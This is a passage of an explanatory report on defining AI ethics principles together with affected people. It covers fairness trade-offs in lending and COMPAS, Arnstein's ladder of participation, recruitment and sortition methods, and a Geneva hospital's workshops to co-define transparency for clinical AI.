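# Defining AI ethics principles with the people they affect: methods, limits and effects on later compliance

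## Why AI ethics principles need defining, and what taking part can mean

An AI ethics principle is a short general norm for artificial intelligence, such as fairness, transparency or accountability. Governments, companies and professional bodies began publishing such principles in large numbers after 2016. Of the 84 documents that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected, 73 included transparency, 68 justice or fairness, and 60 responsibility; no principle appeared in all of them. The number of frameworks has grown since. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites an inventory of 167 frameworks kept by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, and a register of more than 800 AI policy initiatives at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

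The documents agree far more on which principles to name than on what those principles require. Jobin and colleagues found that "transparency" covered calls to publish source code, disclose that AI is in use, state a system's limitations and reveal who invests in it. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies leaned towards technical solutions. "Fairness" covered unbiased data, a right to appeal, access to the benefits of AI and the effects of AI on jobs. Documents that called for accountability rarely defined it, and they differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or whole industries should be accountable. Even units of one company may read the same principle differently depending on region or sector, according to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025).

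In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the ethicist Mittelstadt (2019) attributed this to the concepts themselves. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which people interpret in conflicting ways, in good faith, because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. Vague wording lets them all sign the same document, but their disagreement emerges when somebody has to build or check a system.

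Specification is the step from a general principle to a definition, threshold, requirement or rule that someone can check. It usually takes several stages. A bank might start from "lending should be fair", move to "applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever group they belong to", and end with "that chance may differ by at most five percentage points between groups". A person can accept the first statement and reject the second, or accept both and think five points is too many. Mittelstadt therefore argues that each stage needs its own justification, and that wide agreement on a principle does not support the requirements derived from it. In medicine, much of this specification comes from ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of difficult cases. AI developers have no comparable institutions, so in practice they specify the principles as they see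 fit.

### Two fair ways to lend

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for a loan. Of these, 50 in group A and 25 in group B would repay it. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank can tell exactly who would repay.

| The bank approves | Approval rate, A and B | Good borrowers who get a loan, A and B | Loans that go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would repay | 50% and 25% | 50 of 50 and 25 of 25 | 0 |
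| 25 good borrowers in each group | 25% and 25% | 25 of 50 and 25 of 25 | 0 |
| 50 people in each group, good borrowers first | 50% and 50% | 50 of 50 and 25 of 25 | 25, all in B |

The policy in the top row satisfies equal opportunity, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. It fails statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates overall. Approving 25 people in each group achieves parity, but it turns away half of A's good borrowers and none of B's. A bank can meet both criteria if it makes 25 loans that will fail, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank. Suppose it makes no such loans and approves the same share *t* of good borrowers in each group. Approvals then number 50*t* in A and 25*t* in B, which are equal only when *t* is zero, so the bank can meet both criteria only by lending to nobody.

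People call both of the first two policies fair, and arithmetic alone cannot settle which to choose. The choice depends largely on why fewer people in B would repay. Someone who attributes the gap to low wages and generations of refused credit will see equal opportunity as prolonging that harm. Others believe loans should go to people who are able to repay, and they will object to refusing 25 reliable people because of their group.

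Real lenders also make mistakes, and mistakes bring in further criteria. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recount the best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants high-risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants with the high-risk label, similar proportions of each group went on to reoffend. Both were right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that for any group and any yes-or-no classifier,

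FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group with the outcome, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have it. FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of people with it whom the tool misses. If two groups differ in *p* but have the same PPV, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless the tool is perfect. In the loan example, if 80% of the people who would repay in each group get a loan, and 80% of approved borrowers in each group repay, the bank lends to 20% of the people in A who would default and to fewer than 7% of those in B.

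The EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation and the OECD's principles do not specify a fairness criterion either, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, the regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, and the principles place fairness among democratic values. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that whoever chooses a criterion should state the choice openly, record what it sacrifices and let the people it affects contest it.

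### Affected people, users, stakeholders and the public

The affected population of the bank's system is everyone whose life the system changes, including applicants and their children, whether or not they use it or know it exists. The user may be someone else, such as the loan officer who reads the score. "Stakeholder" is a looser word for anyone with an interest in the outcome, including the bank's shareholders and its regulator. The general public includes people who will never borrow from this bank but may have views on fair lending and may pay for a rescue if the bank fails. A debt adviser who speaks for borrowers without being one is a proxy participant.

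Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues for starting with the people a system is most likely to harm. Young concedes that they will not represent everybody, but argues that they can point to specific changes, whereas a sample of the general public may dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake. The argument is strongest for a particular system with identifiable victims and weaker for a rule that binds a whole country, where people who bear only a small part of the burden still have some claim to be heard.

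Labels often hide these differences. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects, including only those with a documented way for "affected stakeholders, community representatives, or frontline practitioners" to influence decisions. This definition is stricter than most and excludes user testing without such influence, but a project can still meet it by involving caseworkers but no claimants. Mushkani also found that people took part mostly in framing the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model.

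### Degrees of influence

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens over the final result. Its examples came from US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, above all Model Cities, on which Arnstein had advised the government. The ladder has eight rungs, listed here from the bottom up.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | Position of the participants |
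|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | They sit on a committee that exists to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | They attend sessions meant to correct their own attitudes |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | They hear about the plan and have no channel for reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | They give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | They advise, and officials keep the right to decide |
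| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | They negotiate and share decisions under agreed rules |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | They hold most of the seats, or a veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | They govern the programme themselves |

Publishing the bank's fairness criterion would count as informing, surveying applicants about it as consultation, and giving an applicants' organisation a veto over it as delegated power.

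New Haven, Connecticut, illustrates how much the rungs differ. At a meeting about the city's Model Cities proposal, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and called this participation in planning. Residents then demanded control, and a neighbourhood corporation eventually received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and 11 of the 21 seats on the board. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to do so.

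Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, neither officials nor residents form a single bloc, and telling people their rights and options can be an important first step. The ladder also measures only power, so an exercise can rank high on it even when the participants come from a narrow group. Arnstein cited a government review which found that the residents involved in most Model Cities programmes came from the upwardly mobile working class and were unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed or the young. A later typology by the political scientist Archon Fung, which Mushkani also draws on, therefore covers who takes part and how they deliberate, as well as how much authority they have.

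*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 analysis in which Corbett and colleagues applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI. They found that most of it sits low on the ladder, informing or consulting people. This is not a fault if the organiser is open about it. Critics reserve the term "participation-washing" for using apparent public involvement to justify decisions that participants could not change.

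### Where the methods come from

Current methods come from three traditions with different aims. Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed participatory design in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their jobs less skilled. Designers learned how the work was done, workers learned what the technology could do, and the unions gave the workers bargaining power. As the method spread, it often lost union backing. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe in *Power to the People?* how large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office products and cut costs, whether or not the participants benefited. Young sees a trace of this in AI work that improves an existing product for its users without letting anyone question the product's purpose.

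Participatory action research has roots in Latin America. In Colombia the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda studied land and poverty together with peasant organisations, and in Brazil the educator Paulo Freire taught literacy through discussion of the learners' own circumstances. In both cases people investigated their situation to change it. Researchers in education, social work and urban planning have used related methods since at least the 1970s. The approach depends on long relationships between researchers and a community, and it tends to produce small systems for needs the community has identified. This makes it hard to apply to a commercial model with users in a hundred countries.

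Deliberative democracy comes from political philosophy. Jürgen Habermas, one of its main theorists, held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a free exchange of reasons. No such exchange can include everyone, so practitioners commonly select a small group by sortition, a lottery usually balanced to match the population on traits such as age and region. The group hears evidence and deliberates before reaching a judgment. Young cautions that large exercises of this kind often stay abstract. For instance, participants in forums that the technology company Meta ran with Stanford University considered whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

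### Three reasons, three tests

Organisers give three main reasons for involving affected people. *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, by Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, calls these reasons substantive, normative and instrumental, using a scheme that goes back to the political scientist Daniel Fiorino.

The substantive reason for participation is that affected people know things experts do not. In Denver, planners for Model Cities assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same storekeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions. By this reasoning, participation succeeds if it leads to a better decision than the experts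 would have reached alone, so an evaluator needs to know what the experts had planned beforehand.

On the normative view, people have a right to a say in decisions that govern their lives. An evaluator who takes this view would ask whether everyone with a stake could take part at every stage, with real influence over the result. A participation exercise can meet this standard without improving the decision.

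The instrumental reason for participation is that people will accept a result more readily if they had a part in it. Researchers can test this by checking whether participation leads to fewer lawsuits, less resistance and more compliance. Wesselink and colleagues define the instrumental approach as one where the organiser has already fixed the goal and only the details are open. That makes it the easiest of the three to abuse. Birhane and colleagues give an early example from the British empire of the 1920s, where administrators ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from this appearance of participation.

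Organisers often promise all three benefits at once. Wesselink and colleagues doubt that one process can deliver them all. Their interviews with 43 environmental professionals in eleven European countries suggest that instrumental motives tend to dominate, together with a fourth motive they call legalistic, which is holding the exercise because a rule requires it. *If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?* (2022), a review of public engagement in science and technology, found some ad hoc evidence of progress towards the usual goals but no robust evaluation. The review attributes this partly to organisers' incentive to keep their aims vague so that they can declare success whatever happens.

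The reason for involving people also affects who is invited. A bank seeking knowledge would invite people whose irregular incomes its model handles badly. If it wanted to honour a right to take part, it would have to open the process to everyone the model scores, including those with nothing new to tell it. A bank that mainly wanted acceptance would start with the consumer groups most able to block the scheme.

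## Choosing who takes part

Once organisers know why they want people involved, they need to identify whom the system affects, decide which groups must be present, choose how to recruit people, remove the barriers that keep them away, and record who is still missing.

### Whom the system affects

Users are easy to identify, but they may not be the people with most at stake. In *Making AI Inclusive* (2022), Park points out that the exam regulator, Ofqual, was the user of the algorithm that determined UK students' A-level grades in 2020, while the students' university places depended on those grades. Park advises organisers to ask who may be affected by a system but is not usually consulted by developers. For a bank's lending model, these people would include rejected applicants, relatives who guarantee loans, and people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

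Many people affected by an AI system do not know that it exists, so organisers cannot rely on them to come forward. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents and found that only 24% had heard of AI tools that assess how likely someone is to repay a loan, and only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

Few projects can afford to include every group they identify. Size is a poor guide to which groups must be present. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Envisioning Communities* that adding up benefits across a population favours the majority and can hide serious harm to everyone else. A group has a stronger claim to a guaranteed place if it faces severe harm or if its experience differs from what the organisers already know. Groups also have their own minorities. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*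 (2026), a plan for collecting recordings of queer speakers, gives the example of Queer in AI, a network of queer AI researchers. Its members mostly come from richer countries and mostly speak English, so recruiting only through the network would leave out many other queer people.

### Why a representative sample can miss a minority

Suppose that recent immigrants with no local credit history make up 1% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten of them. The 95% margin of error for a percentage, at its widest, is

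1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people who answered. This gives about 3 points for the full sample and 31 points for the ten immigrants. If five of the ten call the bank's model unfair, the true share among all such immigrants could be anything from 19% to 81%. Weighting cannot repair this, because it changes how much the ten answers count without adding an eleventh.

The group also barely affects the overall result. If 95% of these immigrants and 5% of everyone else object to the model, the total is 5.9%. If the immigrants objected at the same rate as everyone else, the total would be 5%, and a survey of 1,000 people is too small to detect that difference reliably.

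Small random panels are likely to leave out small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a randomly drawn jury of 25 has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of including none of its members. A jury would need 299 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Group's share of the population | Expected members in a sample of 1,000 | Margin of error for the group | Chance that a random jury of 25 includes none |
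|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 31 points | 78% |
| 5% | 50 | 14 points | 28% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 points | 7% |

Survey researchers deal with this by oversampling, or recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute did so for Black and Asian people, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the general population, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. A police force that saw only the overall figure would miss that most Black and Asian people were concerned.

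To survey an immigrant group that makes up 1% of the population with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, researchers need about 100 respondents from that group. A general sample would need about 10,000 people to include that many, so it is usually cheaper to look for the 100 directly. The organisers of a jury can reserve seats for the group instead. Three seats out of 25 would give it 12% of the jury. The jury would then no longer mirror the population, and the organisers should say so when they report its verdict.

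### Four recruitment routes

Sortition, or selection by lottery, makes it hard for organisers to hand-pick participants, and it suits rules that will bind everyone. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, explain that organisers usually invite a random set of people, form a pool of those willing to take part, and select from that pool to fill quotas for traits such as age and gender. Typically only 2 to 5% of people are willing, and they differ from the rest. The University of Zurich's *Composition*, a profile of the Swiss Citizens' Assembly of 2025, reports that the pool of 2,004 volunteers had too many men, highly educated people and regular voters. The second lottery corrected most of this, but people who had left school early or seldom voted remained slightly underrepresented.

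Quotas on single traits can still miss people who combine them. Ten young men and ten older women would satisfy a quota for women and a quota for young people without including one young woman. Flanigan and colleagues propose giving each volunteer a chance of selection that offsets how unlikely that person was to volunteer. In a panel of *k* people, volunteer *i* is chosen with probability

*k* × (1/*q*ᵢ) ÷ (the sum of 1/*q* over everyone in the pool)

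where *q* is the probability that a person accepts an invitation. If a retired graduate accepts with probability 5% and a young shift worker with probability 1%, the shift worker gets five times the graduate's chance once both are in the pool. Across the whole process, everyone's chance of a seat then comes out nearly equal. Organisers have to estimate *q* from traits such as age and education, so the method cannot correct for differences that these traits do not capture. Nor does it help a very small group, because equal chances still give 1% of the population about 1% of the seats.

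The source of addresses also affects who can be selected. When the German Bundestag drew the 160 members of a citizens' assembly from municipal population registers, residents over 16 could be selected only if they were registered. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), some members also drop out on or around the first day, which can undo the balance that the lottery achieved.

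**Targeted recruitment** seeks out members of an affected group directly. It can bring together enough of them to compare experiences and disagree with one another, which a single seat on a jury cannot do. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes one pilot assembly reserved for people across Europe who face housing insecurity. The weakness of this method is that organisers choose whom to approach. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) recruited people who shared a cultural identity but did not know one another. The study could identify preferences its participants shared, but could not show that the wider community shared them.

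Some organisers combine random selection with targeted outreach. Hallo Bundestag's *Embedding Constituency Days in Politics* describes one-day meetings between members of the German parliament and about 25 randomly selected residents. The project aims its outreach at people who would not otherwise come, especially those who cannot vote, have lost interest in politics or face structural disadvantage.

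**Community organisations** can reach people who ignore a letter from a stranger. *Recruiting Ethnic and Religious Minorities in a Large National Nonprobability Online Survey* (Horn, Finney and colleagues, 2026) examines a British survey from 2021 in which twelve such organisations helped to write the questions and find respondents. The survey reached more than 14,000 people, including over 9,000 from ethnic and religious minorities, though many came through commercial panels. Of the responses through the open website, 975 named only a community organisation as the source and 964 named only word of mouth. Organisations were the main source for Roma, Gypsy and Traveller respondents.

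Horn and colleagues let each organisation choose how to recruit, so they could not tell exactly whom the organisations had approached or who had refused. They call this a "black box". Groups also differed in how they heard about the survey, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because of the groups' own habits or the methods their organisations preferred. Because the sample was not random, it has no ordinary margin of error, whatever its size.

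**Open calls** cost little and let anyone take part and raise concerns the organisers had not foreseen. In practice, they favour people who have heard of the system, have spare time and expect someone to listen. Online calls also attract careless or dishonest answers, and the checks that screen these out can exclude genuine participants.

The routes work best together. The bank could use a lottery for its main jury, reserve seats for recent immigrants, ask migrant organisations to help fill those seats, and accept written comments from anyone.

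### How AI projects recruit in practice

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI researchers find participants, based on an analysis of 37 participatory projects and interviews with five researchers, four at universities and one at a non-profit. Many projects used several routes. Twenty-two recruited through organisations, 17 through media, websites and other public channels, ten through personal networks and six through events. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants in five.

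Twenty-four projects involved the people who would use the system, but only 14 involved people it would make decisions about. Kim and colleagues chose the projects to show a variety of methods, so these counts do not measure how common each practice is across the field.

All five researchers interviewed relied heavily on personal contacts for recruitment, which the published papers often left unclear. Cold calls had mixed success. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. Another interviewee made cold calls anyway, because staying "too close to home" meant hearing the same views again. Funding was scarce, and several researchers needed technical results for their careers, regardless of what the community needed. One had left out an affected group because the legal and ethical approvals might have added years to the project. That researcher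 later regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

Kim and colleagues interviewed only researchers they already knew, and no community groups. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied the other side of these partnerships in *Come to us first*, interviewing 16 people who had worked on 14 AI projects for non-profits, international organisations or government services. Funders often decided which problem to tackle and how long the work would last. In one case, a technology company offered three months of support and passed over the idea that mattered most to the organisation. The students it supplied published a paper about their model, but nobody ever used the model.

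The interviewees wanted AI teams to approach them before choosing a problem, share leadership throughout, and train staff to run the system after the researchers left. Two of the 14 projects reached real use, a chatbot for farmers and a platform for detecting election misinformation, and both had met all three conditions. Two successes are too few to show that the conditions caused the projects to succeed. Organisations had initiated seven of the projects, including these two, but the other five did not reach real use.

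### May an organisation speak for its members?

Supporters of representation by organisations argue that organisations have knowledge that individuals lack and can stay involved for longer. A disability organisation can follow a project for years, compare many members' experiences and bargain with a company. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees, who worked with Indigenous communities on language technology, said no academic institution had comparable links to a community. Organisations can also pursue complaints that members would be afraid to make in person.

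Critics reply that staff are not the people they serve. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), members of a British public panel on AI describe themselves as "experts in our own lives" rather than technology experts. Staff also answer to funders. An interviewee told Lin and colleagues about building a platform with everything the funder wanted, even though this could mean that no one in the field would use it. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* acknowledges that, unlike many of the people whom public engagement aims to reach, all the members of its expert task force work professionally in AI and digital technology, earn more than a living wage and can spend paid time on the subject. Most do identify as members of marginalised groups.

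The organisations can reply that an individual whom a researcher happens to recruit has no mandate either, and cannot report what other members of the group think. Insisting on direct participation could also leave out the Roma and Traveller respondents whom community organisations were best able to reach. The critics can accept both points and still object when an organisation takes its members' place instead of helping them to attend. Even a study that works closely with organisations may need wider participation. *Terms of Care* (2026), which involved three disability organisations in decisions about data, calls for broader community deliberation in future work.

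The critics have the stronger case when an organisation has not asked its members about the question at hand. An organisation whose members elect its leaders, and which has consulted them on lending, can reasonably negotiate with the bank on their behalf. A debt advice charity has useful evidence about borrowers but no mandate from them, and it may depend on the bank for funding. It is a proxy participant and should be recorded as one. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, failed to do this when they counted service providers as "the community". Where it is safe, organisers can ask organisations to negotiate and also hear from members directly, so that any disagreement between them is visible.

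Some organisers now use a chatbot that answers as if it belonged to an affected group, as a cheaper substitute for consulting the group's members. Partnership on AI gives priority to direct contact with people. A chatbot might help to test a questionnaire, but it has no stake in the decision, and nobody has authorised it to speak for the group.

### Payment, access and safety

Park regards participation as work, so organisers should ask for consent, offer payment and let people withdraw. Organisations need money too, because their staff recruit, translate and reassure people before any meeting. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists training, facilitation, translation and sustained compensation among the things many participatory projects depend on. For a one-hour interview, Lin and colleagues offered community staff a $25 gift card, while Kim and colleagues paid AI researchers $50. Organisers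 need to take care where payment counts as income and could reduce someone's welfare benefits.

Language support has to cover the discussion as well as the invitation. Behavioral Scientist's *Helping Scientists Take Their Research Global* recommends that local experts correct AI-drafted translations and check that the material makes sense in their culture. In a live meeting, people also need interpreters and enough time for interpretation, or fluent speakers will settle matters before others can reply.

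Disabled participants may need captions, sign language interpreters, documents that work with a screen reader, frequent breaks or a way to join from home. Organisers should ask about this in the invitation, while they can still change the venue and format. CORDIS also reports calls for childcare, transport and digital training, and for check-ins throughout the process to find out whether people can still take part. Meeting these needs does not make the group representative. May, Hassan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research* that the disabled people researchers recruit often do not adequately represent the wider group. For example, a panel of confident computer users with one kind of impairment does not represent all of a bank's disabled customers.

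Attending may be dangerous for people without secure immigration status, because a signed form, a recording or a payment that requires a tax number can create evidence of where they live or work. Organisers can collect less information, let a trusted organisation keep the contact details, and explain who could obtain the notes. They should not promise confidentiality that a court order could override. The trusted organisation also takes a risk. *AMINA* (2026), a study of AI for immigrant non-profits, describes volunteer-run, poorly resourced and politically vulnerable groups that depend on trust. If recruitment exposes one member, the group may lose the confidence of many others.

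Repeated consultation can reduce that trust even when nobody is harmed. An interviewee in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) said that partner organisations distrust researchers who "just come and get a paper, and then you're gone". Another kept partners interested by giving them something they could use within three months. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025) advises continuous engagement over a single event, but this takes more of participants' time. Organisers can limit the burden by reading what a community has already told others, reporting back before they ask again, and accepting a refusal.

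### Recording who is missing

Only 17 of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues examined documented how they had recruited every group involved. Researchers also tended to leave failed attempts out of their papers, although one interviewee thought the failures might teach others more than the successes. A useful record starts from the original map and lists how many people in each group were invited, accepted, attended and stayed to the end. It also names the groups the organisers chose not to invite and why, along with any reasons people gave for refusing.

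When organisations recruit participants, the organisers of the exercise can still ask each participant how they heard about it and let them tick several answers, as Horn and colleagues recommend. The organisers then learn something about how participants were reached without dictating how the organisations work. For very small groups, exact numbers may identify individuals, so a published record may have to give only a range.

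Organisers should limit their claims to what the record of who took part supports. If no recent immigrants sat on the bank's jury, its verdict may show what other residents consider fair, but the bank cannot cite it as evidence that recent immigrants accept the lending model.

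## Workshops that turn a principle into requirements: the case of transparency in a hospital

Once the right people have agreed to take part, an organiser needs to turn a word like "transparency" into something a developer can build and an inspector can check. Procedures that draw out what people value or require are called elicitation. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete example from Geneva University Hospitals. Over six one-hour workshops, staff, students and patients worked on 20 indicators, which are concrete items that can be checked to see whether a principle is met. They then judged features that would put the indicators into practice.

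The researchers wanted transparency to help people rely on an AI system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Doctors sometimes follow bad advice from a machine and sometimes discard good advice. Explanations do not reliably prevent either error, and sometimes they make people more likely to follow bad advice. The researchers therefore treated the amount and kind of transparency a hospital needs as a question to answer separately for each use.

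### Six workshops

The team selected 31 of 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, four software developers, four administrators, two communication staff, a researcher, three medical students, four patients, an informal carer and a parent. Four more people joined at the fourth workshop to replace those who had left. Between 20 and 29 people attended each session, in mixed groups of roughly five to ten.

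| Workshop | What goes in | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Seven open questions | Write one idea per sticky note, then discuss | 275 comments, which researchers sort into ten themes |
| 2. Card-sorting | Candidate indicators | Place each one in a tier of importance and argue for the choice | A ranked list |
| 3. Thresholds | The indicators and five clinical scenarios | Rate the risk, and the least transparency they would accept | A profile of demands for each scenario |
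| 4. Re-rating | The same scenarios and a technical briefing | Rate everything again, then discuss | Thresholds before and after the briefing |
| 5. Legal round table | Questions from workshops 3 and 4 | Discuss them with lawyers | Legal limits and wording for the solutions |
| 6. Solutions | Features drafted by the research team | Rate each as unacceptable (0), in need of rework (1) or satisfactory (2) | A list of accepted, disputed and rejected features |

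The first workshop offered no definition of transparency, so that participants' own concerns would come first. All 29 people who answered a questionnaire beforehand had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. The largest theme, with 82 comments, combined regulation, economics and the environment. There were 45 comments on where an AI system's answers come from and 45 on how such systems work.

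Card-sorting makes people choose among things they might otherwise all call important. Each participant placed every indicator under "essential", "useful but not essential" or "accessory", with a brief debate after each card. The organisers told them to ignore feasibility. The right to have a human review an automated decision came first, with 84% calling it essential. Explaining the factors behind a decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence each reached 68%. How often people mention a subject is evidently a poor guide to whether they will call it essential. The environment belonged to the theme with the most comments in the first workshop, but the two indicators on environmental impact reached only 4%.

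The researchers took 26 candidate indicators for the cards from a Swiss e-government standard, the EU AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard for AI developers, not directly from the sticky notes. The list then shrank to 18. The team's companion paper, *A Zoo of AI Transparency Indicators* (Bjelogrlic et al., 2026), describes 25 participants sorting 18 indicators, which suggests that the researchers made the cut before anyone saw the cards. Participants kept raising data confidentiality and patient consent, which were not on the list, and the team added both for the last workshop.

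This was a serious gap. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers in Europe on 24 things they might want to know about a medical AI device. The item that came first was whether the device protects personal data. An open first session is of little use if the next one starts from a list that experts wrote for another purpose.

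### Thresholds and solutions

In the third workshop participants rated the minimum transparency they would need, from 1 to 10, before they would accept each of five uses of AI. The uses ran from informing a patient to recommending treatment. These are the averages from the fourth workshop, after the briefing:

| Use of AI | All 18 indicators | Human review | Environmental impact of training |
|---|---|---|---|
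| Chatbot that answers patients' questions | 6.5 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Tool that summarises documents for clinicians | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Triage, or ranking patients by urgency | 7.4 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Proposing a diagnosis | 7.7 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Recommending treatment | 7.7 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

The overall average rose at every step, though by only 0.03 points at the last, whereas perceived risk peaked at triage. Bjelogrlic and colleagues infer that people's demands for transparency depend more on the consequences for the patient than on the risk they perceive at that moment.

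The panel is too small to support fine distinctions. Individual ratings typically had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points. With 27 raters and a standard deviation of 3, the average for one indicator in one scenario would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, even if the hospital had drawn the raters at random. The gap between the chatbot and the clinical uses is more believable than the order of the last three rows. A hospital can use the thresholds to decide where to demand more transparency, but a developer can't build a system from a score such as "8.2 out of 10", so someone still has to specify what the system must provide.

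Before that step, the participants met the lawyers. They asked who is liable when nobody can explain an AI system's output, when software counts as a medical device, how much explanation the law requires and when a hospital may reuse patient data. The timing makes sense because participants who met the lawyers first might have asked only for what the law already provides, while a group that met them last might have approved features that the hospital could not lawfully introduce. Participants later accepted several solutions that reflect this session, including notices about data handling, a charter for governing AI and stronger external audits.

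In the last workshop, eight small groups rated concrete solutions. The groups accepted the solution as it stood in 79 of 151 evaluations. In another 44, the solution scored well on average but divided the groups. In 26 it needed rework, and in two the groups rejected it. One of the rejected solutions would have recorded AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan.

Participants proposed only four of the 151 solutions. The research team drafted the rest, but none for the environmental indicators. If every group rated every solution within the hour, each group had less than 24 seconds per solution. Acceptance at that speed may mean only that nobody saw an immediate objection, so a hospital would be wise to discuss the most expensive features again at greater length.

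### What one briefing can prove

The fourth workshop tested whether people demanded transparency only because AI was unfamiliar to them. If so, a hospital could train its staff instead of changing its software. Participants heard a briefing of at most 20 minutes on why some models are hard to interpret, several techniques for explaining or grounding their output, and the limits of each technique. Then they rated the five scenarios again.

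Average thresholds rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points in most scenarios and by 0.25 at most, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Participants who had learned what explanation techniques can and cannot do still wanted about as much transparency as before. Bjelogrlic and colleagues argue from this that training should not be offered as a substitute for transparent systems. They also write that participants' appetite for transparency "grew", which their figures do not support.

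Participants may not have been asking for what the briefing explained. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, only three of 20 clinicians showed spontaneous interest in formal explanation tools, such as rankings of the factors behind a prediction. The clinicians mostly wanted enough information to use the AI safely in their daily work.

However, the experiment was weak. Everyone heard the briefing, so there was no comparison group. The same people filled in the same form twice and may have repeated their earlier answers. The second time, they had 25 minutes for 90 thresholds, or about 17 seconds each. The average could also have stayed stable because people changed their answers in opposite directions. The result is therefore little guide to the effect of a longer course, or to what staff would demand after watching a system make mistakes.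 Citizens' juries, some of which have also considered AI explanations, give people days to learn.

### One indicator from start to finish

In the first workshop, human review was among the safeguards that participants most often suggested unprompted. In the second, 21 of 25 people called it essential and nobody called it accessory.

Of the scenarios, triage had the highest threshold for human review, and participants agreed on it unusually closely, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points against 3.1 for the chatbot. In discussion, they treated human oversight as a precondition for using AI in triage, but as a safeguard in other settings. In the final workshop, held after the lawyers' session on liability and hospital governance, the 13 solutions for human review averaged 1.86 out of 2. A related indicator, access to a human contact, scored lower, at 1.55. Support for it weakened in the scenarios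 with the highest stakes because participants doubted that the hospital could provide such a contact.

An accepted solution may still need more detail before anyone can check it. Suppose the hospital lets patients ask a nurse to reassess an AI triage ranking. It still has to decide how fast the nurse must respond, whether the nurse may overrule the system, and who tells patients that they can ask. Without a deadline, the hospital could answer requests after patients have gone home and still claim to have met the indicator.

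### Whose requirements these are

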